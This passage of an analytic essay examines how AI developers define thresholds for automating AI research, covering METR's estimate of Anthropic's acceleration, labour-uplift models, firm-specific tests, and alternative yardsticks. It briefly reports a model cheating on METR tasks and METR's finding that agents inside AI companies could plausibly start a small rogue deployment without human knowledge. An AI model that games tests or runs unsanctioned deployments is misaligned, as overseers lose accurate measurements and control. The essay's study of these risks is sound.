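The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR also varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The range is wide because the index has no natural unit, so the "twice as fast" estimate depends partly on how METR spaced the scale. If the hardest recent tasks are placed further apart, the newest models appear to have improved more, even though their answers are the same.

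When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a correction of that error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the 1.4 figure a poorer guide to Anthropic's own progress.

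It was also unclear whether the pace had changed for good or Anthropic had made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, discusses model size as another explanation for the jump. There is a limit to how often a firm can build a larger model, so such a gain need not continue. The public models alone can reasonably be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit. However, a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits quite well, and it would leave Anthropic short of a doubling.

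| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| One jump at Mythos, then a steeper trend (dprkay) | 1.63 after the jump |

Most of the METR team concluded that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They also drew on evidence beyond the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Readers can therefore check the weaker part of the argument but must trust METR for the rest. METR itself thought that readers had to rely on it more than they should.

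The cause of a speed-up is harder to establish than the speed itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. METR thought factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for favouring AI as the explanation.

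### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied the work of Anthropic's researchers by much more than two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the multiple at about ten. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

She begins with the split between computation and algorithms. AI speeds up only the algorithmic part, so that part has to accelerate by more than the total. Let *s* be the share of normal progress, in logarithms, that comes from growth in training computation. If computation keeps growing at its usual rate, a doubling overall requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of:

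(2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

The factor is 3 if computation supplies half of normal progress, as in Anthropic's example, and 2.5 if it supplies a third. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Her next step is from algorithms to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so more labour alone has a limited effect. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and gives them equal weight:

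pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment computing^0.5

If computing for experiments follows its previous trend, researchers' labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. AI must therefore multiply that labour by 4 to double the speed of progress, and by 9 to triple it.

The last step allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the firm is still hiring at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra judges that after several months at that pace, the necessary uplift is about tenfold, with a wide margin either way.

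She does not show how she gets from 4–9 to 10, but an example with invented figures makes it plausible. Suppose that at the old pace the research staff had to double every year to offset the growing difficulty. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 2.5, or 5.7, in a year. Hiring still doubles the staff, so AI has to provide a further 2.8-fold increase. The uplift would start at 2.5 squared, or 6.25, and reach about 10.5 after six months.

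Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world. The extra time is more useful than ten times as many colleagues, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The following table assumes that computation supplies half of normal progress, and leaves out diminishing returns. The second and third rows take METR's speeds of 1.9 and 1.4 and attribute 80% of the extra pace to AI.

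| Overall speed due to AI | Speed of algorithmic progress | Uplift if labour has 70% of the weight | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Cotra's premise) | 3 | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |
| 1.72 | 2.44 | 3.6 | 6 | 20 |
| 1.32 | 1.64 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The weight on labour matters most, and there is little direct evidence about it. The low values for labour uplift are well within the roughly fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March. The high values are so large that they cast doubt on the formula. In a Cobb-Douglas function, a firm can always make up for scarce computing power with enough extra labour. In a real laboratory, having ten times as many ideas may just mean a longer wait for the same chips. If so, AI must have sped up progress in some other way, perhaps by choosing better experiments or running them with less computing power, and "labour uplift" is the wrong term for the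 gain.

Cotra finds support in Anthropic staff's October estimate that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa reports that the figure came from informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji reactions, and that METR regarded it as very loose evidence. METR's trials with software developers showed that people misjudge their own speed. Todd contrasts what staff say about themselves with a much lower estimate of labour uplift, 1.6 times, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A range of 2 to 39 would also have been consistent with almost any poll result.

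Despite these doubts, the general point holds, because researchers have to speed up by more than progress does in every row of the table. Anthropic therefore settled on the more demanding reading when it clarified in April that it meant a doubling of progress, not of productivity. If computation supplies half of progress and labour is given half the weight, a firm whose researchers became twice as productive would progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

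### From "not yet" to "met"

In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it had stayed below the threshold.

The private version of the report was less definite. METR read it and, according to Brinsa, found a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

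METR was right about the wording. Its own intervals were too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was some way below the threshold, while the private figures put it at the threshold. Anthropic had not necessarily misreported a crossing, though. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July 15. Cotra, writing in November about the more recent data, thought it had been crossed.

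Anthropic changed its position across three securities filings over about two weeks. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened to it before, and by then it was also warning that it might meet the threshold imminently. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on expected progress. It removed a statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

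The words "observe or expect" in the policy permit this. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores measure research that the firm has already finished, and a developer that waited for several generations of models to confirm a faster trend could be most of a year late. However, outsiders can't check an expectation as they can check a trend. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material it redacted from METR's assessment.

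An unsupported declaration of this kind is less worrying than an unsupported denial, because Anthropic took on extra obligations by making it. But if a firm can use a private forecast to declare that it has crossed the threshold, it can also use one to deny it.

In the August report, Anthropic called the doubling a potential early warning. The danger is self-reinforcing progress that multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. If the baseline is 9-fold growth a year, that is about 3 to 10.5 normal years of progress in one, so a doubling would come first. On the 2025 policy's 35-fold baseline, a thousandfold increase is about two normal years of progress, so the warning would come at the same time as the mildest form of the danger. The July test gives earlier notice only if Anthropic's true baseline is much slower than the 2018–2024 average.

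### The firm's own past and its own hiring

A threshold based on the rate of progress leaves researchers out of its definition, but Anthropic still measures its progress against what its researchers achieved before AI helped them much. If progress was slow in that earlier period, current progress looks faster by comparison. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may have raised METR's estimate.

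The July wording guards against this by using the fastest extended rate as well as the expected one. Suppose AECI rose by 18 points a year during Anthropic's fastest three generations without significant AI help. The recent rate of 29 points a year would be nearly twice the average of about 15, but only 1.6 times that fastest rate. This safeguard is difficult to apply because someone has to decide when AI's help became significant. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 came mainly from factors other than AI's help. If that faster period lasted for three generations and Anthropic counted it as progress without significant AI help, the threshold for all later progress would be higher.

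Hiring causes a similar problem. Better data alone would not settle METR's guess of 80%, because when two causes multiply each other, their shares depend on the order in which one counts them. Suppose a firm doubles its research staff and AI triples what each person produces, so that output rises from 1 to 6. If AI is counted first, it adds 2 units and the new staff add 3, so AI's share of the gain is 40%. If the staff are counted first, they add 1 unit and AI adds 4, so AI's share is 80%. Better models can also bring in revenue that pays for more staff and computing, which makes AI partly responsible for the other causes of the gain.

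Whether the firm meets Anthropic's first condition depends on how much of the extra pace comes from AI. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, the firm would have progressed at 1.18 times its old rate without AI. Its progress is therefore only 1.6 times what it would be without AI, which fails the condition. If AI supplies all of the extra pace, the ratio is 1.9, which is close to the threshold. An outsider with Anthropic's benchmark scores could estimate how fast its models are improving, but would need its hiring records, its computing budget and a view of how its people work to tell which ratio applies.

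## Whether a crossing means the same at different firms

Developers differ in whom they employ, what they pay and how many chips they have, so two developers with the same model could reach opposite conclusions about whether it has crossed the threshold.

### One model, two firms

Firm A employs 200 researchers at $4 million a year each, mostly to invent new training methods. Firm B employs 3,000 engineers at $250,000 each, mostly to maintain data pipelines, repeat known experiments and repair failed training runs. The two payrolls are almost equal, at $800 million and $750 million. Both firms have the same model, which can do everything B's engineers do but can't yet choose a research direction, the main part of the job at A. A copy of the model that works as much as one person costs $2 million a year to run. Each firm uses a substitution test with a limit of five times the cost of its staff.

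| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the whole job? | No | Yes |
| Running cost per copy | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost limit per person | $20 million | $1.25 million |
| Ability part of the test | Not met | Met |
| Cost part of the test | Met | Not met |

Both firms would report that the model is below their threshold. Firm A could easily afford the model but can't replace anyone with it, while Firm B could replace everyone but would pay eight times what its engineers cost.

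The two firms would also cross for different reasons. If running costs fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye estimate for benchmark scores, B would cross in a little over two months without any improvement in what the model can do. A would cross only when a model learned to choose research directions, however cheap the model became. B would cross first, but its crossing might matter less. If better AI depends mainly on new methods, automating B's routine work would speed up progress only modestly.

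A test based on the rate of progress could reverse the order, putting A closer to the threshold even though B is closer to a substitution threshold. Suppose the model triples what each person produces at both firms. A has more chips than 200 people can keep busy, while B's engineers have to wait for chips. In the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra uses, labour might have a weight of 0.7 at A and 0.3 at B. Algorithmic progress would then become 2.2 times as fast at A and 1.4 times as fast at B.

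The tests don't work at a firm with almost no human researchers, though such a firm would be closer than any other to the self-accelerating loop that the thresholds are meant to detect. If two people direct thousands of agents, "our entire set" of researchers means those two people, and a model could replace the whole staff by doing their work. If the firm has no researchers, any model passes the ability part because there is nobody to replace, and no model passes the cost part because the limit would be five times zero. A firm that began with agents also lacks the record of progress without AI that Anthropic's July test requires.

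The other extreme is an outsider who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. This user has no research staff, and so no workforce, payroll or past rate of progress against which to measure a threshold. With $100 million for computing, the user could run 50 copies of the model in the example, equivalent to 50 of B's engineers. The same spending would enlarge B's workforce by less than 2%. Fifty engineers doing routine work could not build a frontier model without chips for experiments, so the danger depends heavily on what else the user owns. Google likewise notes in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that most of its threat models for AI research involve well-resourced actors.

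### What a crossing could report

A developer that announces a crossing might be describing the model itself, the model as used inside one organisation, or the organisation's pace. Each calls for different precautions.

| Fact reported | How one could check it | Precautions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do certain research work | Give it the same work somewhere else | Protecting the weights, deciding whether to publish them |
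| The model can do the work inside this firm | Observe it with the firm's code, tools and permissions | Monitoring internal use, limiting access, reviewing the model's code |
| The firm's AI is improving much faster | Compare its recent models with its earlier ones | More frequent assessment, outside review, slowing development |

The need to protect a model's weights depends on what the model could do elsewhere, because a thief would get the weights but not the organisation that built them. The need for monitoring depends on what the firm lets the model do. If B lets its model change its training code unsupervised, while A uses a stronger model only to answer questions, B has more need to monitor its model. The time people have to prepare for the next model depends on the pace of progress, regardless of who or what drives it.

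Google's framework has separate levels for accelerating AI development and automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level only if it "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has in fact accelerated, so an identical copy that nobody had used would not qualify. Google recommends security level 3 for such a model, one level lower than for automation, partly because the weights are worth less without the workflows around them. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said that acceleration and automation would probably appear together but that either alone could raise some of the risks.

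Anthropic has the same plans, including its most ambitious security research, for both ways of crossing its threshold. A doubling of Anthropic's pace is weak evidence of how useful its model weights would be to a thief. If the doubling came mostly from tools staff built around the model, someone who stole only the weights would gain much less than Anthropic had. If a shortage of chips was holding Anthropic back, a state with chips to spare could gain more from the weights than Anthropic does. A single trigger is simpler and can start the security work before anyone has settled what caused the speed-up, but a reader can't infer from the crossing how dangerous a stolen copy would be.

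### Google DeepMind and Anthropic in autumn 2026

Google and Anthropic gave seemingly opposite answers within a few weeks of each other. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said that people remained involved, although AI was automating some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold.

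The two statements are less opposed than they appear. Google described progress it had already observed, whereas Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The closest comparison to Google's "not significant" is Anthropic's last public estimate of its observed progress, in August, which was a significant speed-up of less than a factor of two. The firms still disagree, but much less than a comparison between a crossed threshold and no acceleration would suggest.

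The figures on automation are even harder to compare. If 88% of Google's code changes needed a human, about 12% did not. Anthropic rated 26% of its research and development as led by Claude and none as fully autonomous. Google's 12% falls between those two figures, so which company appears to have automated more depends on which one is used for the comparison. Google also counted code changes, while Anthropic counted tasks, many of which involve no code. Anthropic's "led by Claude" category includes work that people supervise, which Google might well have counted as steered by a human.

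Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29 (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu was speaking to the *Financial Times* and did not claim that the process runs by itself. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

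His remark and the October finding can both be true. Four releases in five weeks show that Google is shipping faster, but the models are variants of one generation, so their number is weak evidence of how fast capability is growing. AI could also be a major cause of Google's progress while that progress stays on its old trend, if research is getting harder at the same time. Or the situation may have changed in six weeks. The October report is the better evidence about pace because it addresses it directly, and the interview is evidence about the cause. Neither gives an estimate of how fast Google would progress without AI.

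### Four explanations for the difference

Anthropic may have had models that were better at research. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell when it included other developers' models. This would happen if Anthropic had sped up more than its rivals, but an index that underrated Anthropic's earlier models could also have caused the drop.

The firms may instead have measured similar progress differently. Google uses an internal capability index, and Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) includes an "OpenAI ECI" along with measures such as the number of experiments and the use of agents relative to labour costs. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration runs from 1.1, which might well count as "not significant", to 2.9, which would be far more than a doubling. The choice of scale could therefore account for the whole difference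 between the firms' verdicts.

A firm's organisation and history can both affect whether it crosses a threshold. A smaller or younger firm may find it easier to rebuild its working methods around agents, while a larger one has more existing code, more rules for approving changes and more teams to coordinate. A firm's earlier pace also matters if the threshold measures acceleration. Suppose two firms both improve by 30 points this year on the same index, and one improved by 15 points the year before while the other improved by 28. The first has doubled its pace and the second has barely accelerated, although they may have equally good models. A firm that was already improving quickly will therefore find it harder to cross this kind of threshold.

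The last explanation is that the companies disclosed different amounts. Anthropic warned investors in securities filings, where a company has legal reasons to mention risks it might leave out elsewhere. METR had also read the private version of the August report and could tell the public that it was less confident. If only the public version had existed, Anthropic and Google would have looked more alike. The Argon report has separate sections on independent outside testing for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but not for its assessment of AI research.

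Public evidence can narrow these possibilities a little. The amount of code that AI writes can't explain the difference by itself, because AI writes most of the code at both firms. Neither firm says that its models can fully replace its researchers, so that can't explain the difference either. Separating the effect of the models from that of the organisations would require something like having Google's staff work with Claude and Anthropic's with Gemini. To separate the effect of the measures from both, someone would have to score the two firms' models, including the unreleased ones, on one index with the same assumptions.

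METR, an outside body, has already had some of the necessary access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about trends in their pace of progress. METR assessed the firms, rather than particular models, for the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very robust.

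METR deliberately avoided inviting prominent comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It said that it depends on good working relationships with them, and that this affected the pilot's design. Each company could redact or anonymise its own information, and could leave without public notice until it had approved some of that information for release. These terms probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but they also mean that readers can't tell from the published report which firm was closest to automating its research, even if METR has a good idea.

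### Commitments that depend on rivals

The difficulty of comparing firms has practical consequences, because Anthropic has made some of its promises depend on what its competitors have built. Anthropic sets out two situations in which it would delay development and deployment if necessary:

- Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay until it has one or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
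- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and must delay until it can.

Whether a model is "highly capable" depends on Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which refers to "our" models, "our" research scientists and engineers, and rates of progress that "we" have observed. Anthropic doesn't explain how to apply it to a rival's model. A Gemini model might count if it could replace Anthropic's researchers, if it could replace Google's, or if Google's pace of progress had doubled. For firms as different as A and B, these readings could give different answers.

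The pace route is hard to apply even within one firm, because a doubling occurs across a series of models and Anthropic has to decide which of them is highly capable. Its November declaration did not settle this, since it rested partly on future models and came a day after Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short.

After that declaration, the commitment for a firm in the lead may depend on how Anthropic assesses Google and OpenAI. If Anthropic accepts Google's October finding and judges by pace, it may conclude that Google has no highly capable model. That would bring Anthropic closer to an obligation to delay, though it would still need clear evidence about every other competitor. If it gives more weight to Kavukcuoglu's remark, it may conclude that Google is about to have such a model, which would move Anthropic further from that obligation.

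Uncertainty also releases Anthropic from the commitments, since one requires "clear evidence" and the other "strong evidence". If Anthropic can't tell whether a rival's model is highly capable, it lacks clear evidence of a lead and may also lack strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are safe. In that case, neither commitment would apply. Nor would either apply if a single careless rival were close behind. The less comparable the firms' thresholds are, the less often the commitments will apply.

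Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. This allows for caution, but if Anthropic didn't pause, an outsider could not show that it had broken a promise.

Google also depends on comparisons, but less heavily. Its framework lets it treat its security for a model as adequate if it is at least as strong as what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. Google may also relax its recommendation if publicly available models with weaker security can already do much the same things. To use either provision for AI research, Google has to decide which outside models are similar, and it couldn't determine that from a rival's announcement that the rival had crossed its own threshold.

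### What the law requires

The main laws let developers define their own thresholds rather than setting a common definition. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also describe how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, and send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and by a list of routes to them, including help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that evades its developer's control. AI research automation is not on the list, so it matters under the law only as a possible step towards a listed harm.

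As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on frameworks that developers write for themselves and has no common threshold for AI research automation.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lists the capability to automate AI research and development among the possible sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider. Its description of loss of control includes AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI systems. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may add other metrics. A substitution test fits that requirement better than a doubling of the firm's pace, which is not a capability of any one model. But the Code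 does not specify how much research a model must automate to reach a tier, or whose researchers it must match.

All three regimes therefore require developers to explain their thresholds, but not to set them at the same level. California can also penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, which makes a clear threshold more credible but gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer a vague one.

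Anthropic favours more uniform rules across developers in the long run. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, deciding which must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments for safety are adequate. It also recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence. It acknowledges that, in the meantime, developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

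### Whether firm-specific lines suit firm-specific risks

The best defence of the present arrangement is that the firms face different risks, so they should not expect a crossing to mean the same thing everywhere. If B lets a model run its training jobs and A does not, B needs better monitoring, however the model scores on a common test. If A's progress doubles while B's stays level, A's safety staff have less time to prepare. On this view, a common line would be too strict for one firm or too lax for the other, and the thresholds were not designed for comparing the two.

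Model theft is a hard case for this defence. Once falling costs bring B across its threshold, B tightens the security around its weights. A holds an identical copy but remains below its own threshold, so it keeps the lighter protection. A thief would therefore target A, whose copy is easier to steal. B's extra spending would protect its own copy but do little to stop the thief from getting the model. The thief's use of the model would not depend on whether the Developer it was stolen from had employed inventors or pipeline engineers.

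The developers' own reasoning about security supports a common threshold across firms. Anthropic recommends that the industry defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, a standard based on the attacker. Google also wants the whole field to adopt its security measures for the automation level, but it defines that level by reference to teams "at Google". Another developer would have to guess how its model would perform at Google, where it can't test it, or substitute its own teams, which would produce a different threshold.

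Suppose A sells B access to a model but keeps the weights on its own computers. B still has to decide what the model may do in its systems and who will check the work, and A's judgement that the model can't replace A's researchers doesn't help B decide. The defence of firm-specific thresholds therefore holds for monitoring, where the risk arises from B's own use, but fails for protecting the weights. A guards them according to what they could do for A, even though it knows that the model can already do all the work of a customer's 3,000 engineers.

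If A published the weights, it could no longer correct that mistake, because nobody could recall the copies. B could cross its threshold a few months later, or a user with far more computing power could automate work that A had never considered. Before release, A would have to judge the model by what the most capable people likely to download it could do with it, even though it would know nothing about most of them.

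## Yardsticks that do not depend on the firm's workforce

How closely a developer should guard a model depends on what the model could do for anyone who obtained it, and the developer's own staff are a poor guide to that. A better yardstick would meet four requirements:

- It keeps its meaning over time, so that a result from 2028 refers to the same ability as one from 2026.
- It allows comparison between firms, so that a model gets the same result whoever owns it.
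- It tracks the feared speed-up, in which AI does a growing part of the research that produces better AI.
- Outsiders can check it without relying on the developer's word.

A yardstick based on a firm's own workforce tracks the speed-up fairly well, because the researchers work where it would happen, but it fails the other three requirements. Most of the alternatives do better on those three but track the speed-up less well.

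### Fixed research tasks

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare AI agents with outside experts on the same research problems. The benchmark has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as writing a fast kernel or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. Each task has a poor starting solution, which scores 0, and a strong solution by the designers, which scores 1. The team collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts.

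The experts made some progress in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the designers' solution in 24%. Their standing against the AI agents depended on the time limit. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. A threshold that refers to such tasks must therefore fix the time limit.

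Those results are now out of date. In early 2026, a METR employee reported in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of the tasks in a larger METR suite, which includes tasks from RE-Bench. Newer tests are closer to real work. *ARE-bench* (2026), for example, takes its tasks from real researchers' sessions and workspaces. In November 2026, METR also reported results on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

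Tasks like these still separate models from experts, but people have to grade them. When METR's employees decide which evaluations are useful, the yardstick again depends on a workforce, though it is METR's rather than the developer's.

Fixed tasks allow good comparisons between firms if everyone uses the same tools and time limits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that scores are sensitive to such details. The tasks remain valid only while their solutions stay out of training data. Outsiders can run them on any public model, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one. The tasks are a poor measure of the speed-up, because a model can do well on a well-defined problem without being able to run a research project.

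### Time horizons

A time horizon summarises a model's results on many tasks as a length of time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled outsiders to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which has roughly this form:

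chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes people, *H* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish several times faster than people.

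Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the estimates in METR's data file as of October 2026. They include these models:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
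| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Opus 4.6 is well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% success but slightly behind it at 80%, although the intervals overlap. Mythos Preview has a horizon of 17 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%. Those two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.8, and the curve then predicts 95% success only on tasks that take people about 27 minutes. A firm that replaces a researcher needs high reliability, which METR finds hardest to measure.

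Estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, because only five of the 228 take people that long. The estimates also depend on how cheating is scored. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A developer with a 40-hour threshold could have placed the model above or below it by choosing a different scoring rule.

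METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also write in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Time horizons can be compared across firms, and METR publishes its analysis code and data. The meaning of a time horizon is fairly stable, but the estimates can change. METR lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12 after correcting an error, so a threshold would have to name a version of the test.

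Horizons also don't show why models are improving. Metavert puts horizon growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, roughly double the pace (ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1). The change began when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code, so automation is unlikely to have caused it. A rate-of-progress test based only on horizons might have indicated the feared loop two years too early.

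### Outside researchers and public wages

A panel of outside researchers could replace the firm's staff as the reference workforce. The organisers would have to keep the panel's original results as a fixed baseline, because the panel would change over time. If it repeated the tasks every year, its members would be using newer AI tools each time. If a fifth of them left annually, only about half of the original members would remain after three years.

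A task's measured length also depends on who attempts it. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average but know little about the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that a task's length is based only on the people who completed it. If ten people try a task, and three finish in 20, 25 and 32 hours while seven give up after 40, the geometric mean of the completed times is about 25 hours. An easier task that all ten finished in 25 hours would get the same length.

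A panel can grade open-ended work that a computer can't score. It can also compare AI alone, people alone and people working with AI, as Chan and colleagues propose. If AI alone does as well as people with AI, the AI meets the condition for replacing an AI-assisted worker on those tasks. A panel can test this without using the firm's staff.

Asking outsiders for their opinion of a model is cheaper but less informative. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, by a METR employee, argues that the public may distrust a developer's survey of its own employees, but that outside forecasters may not know enough about such a fast-moving field.

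A fixed record of results keeps its meaning over time and is the same for every firm, and others can check it if the panel publishes its methods and work. It measures the speed-up only as well as its tasks represent real research.

Public wage data could replace the firm's payroll in the cost condition. Suppose official statistics put a researcher's pay at $150,000 a year. With Anthropic's factor of five, an AI replacement could then cost up to $750,000. If the firm pays its researchers $1 million, the limit based on its own payroll would be $5 million. If costs fell 13-fold a year, a replacement that costs $20 million today would meet the lower limit in about 15 months and the higher one in about 6.5 months. A regulator could remove this delay by setting the limit at 33 times the public wage, which is almost the same as five times the firm's pay.

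A limit based on official wages would be the same for every firm and easy to check, and a bidding war among a few laboratories would barely affect it. But official wages usually leave out pay in shares, and they too would change if AI altered the demand for researchers. They also do not measure the ability part of the test, so on their own they do not track the speed-up.

### Training-compute triggers

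Training compute is a yardstick that is the same for every developer, and the law already uses it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 sets the threshold for the frontier models it covers at 10^26. These thresholds help determine which developers have legal duties and are not meant to show whether a model can automate research.

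Training computation is easier to check than ability because it requires chips, electricity and money, all of which leave records. However, Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computation they use, although the EU requires some disclosure.

Models trained with a fixed amount of computation also become more capable every year as algorithms improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient annually, as in Anthropic's illustration. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need only 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, far below California's threshold. If automated research made algorithms 27 times as efficient in a single year, the same model would need only 3.7 × 10^24. The threshold would therefore go out of date fastest when the feared loop began. It also does not count the computing that a developer uses to run thousands of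 copies of a finished model as researchers.

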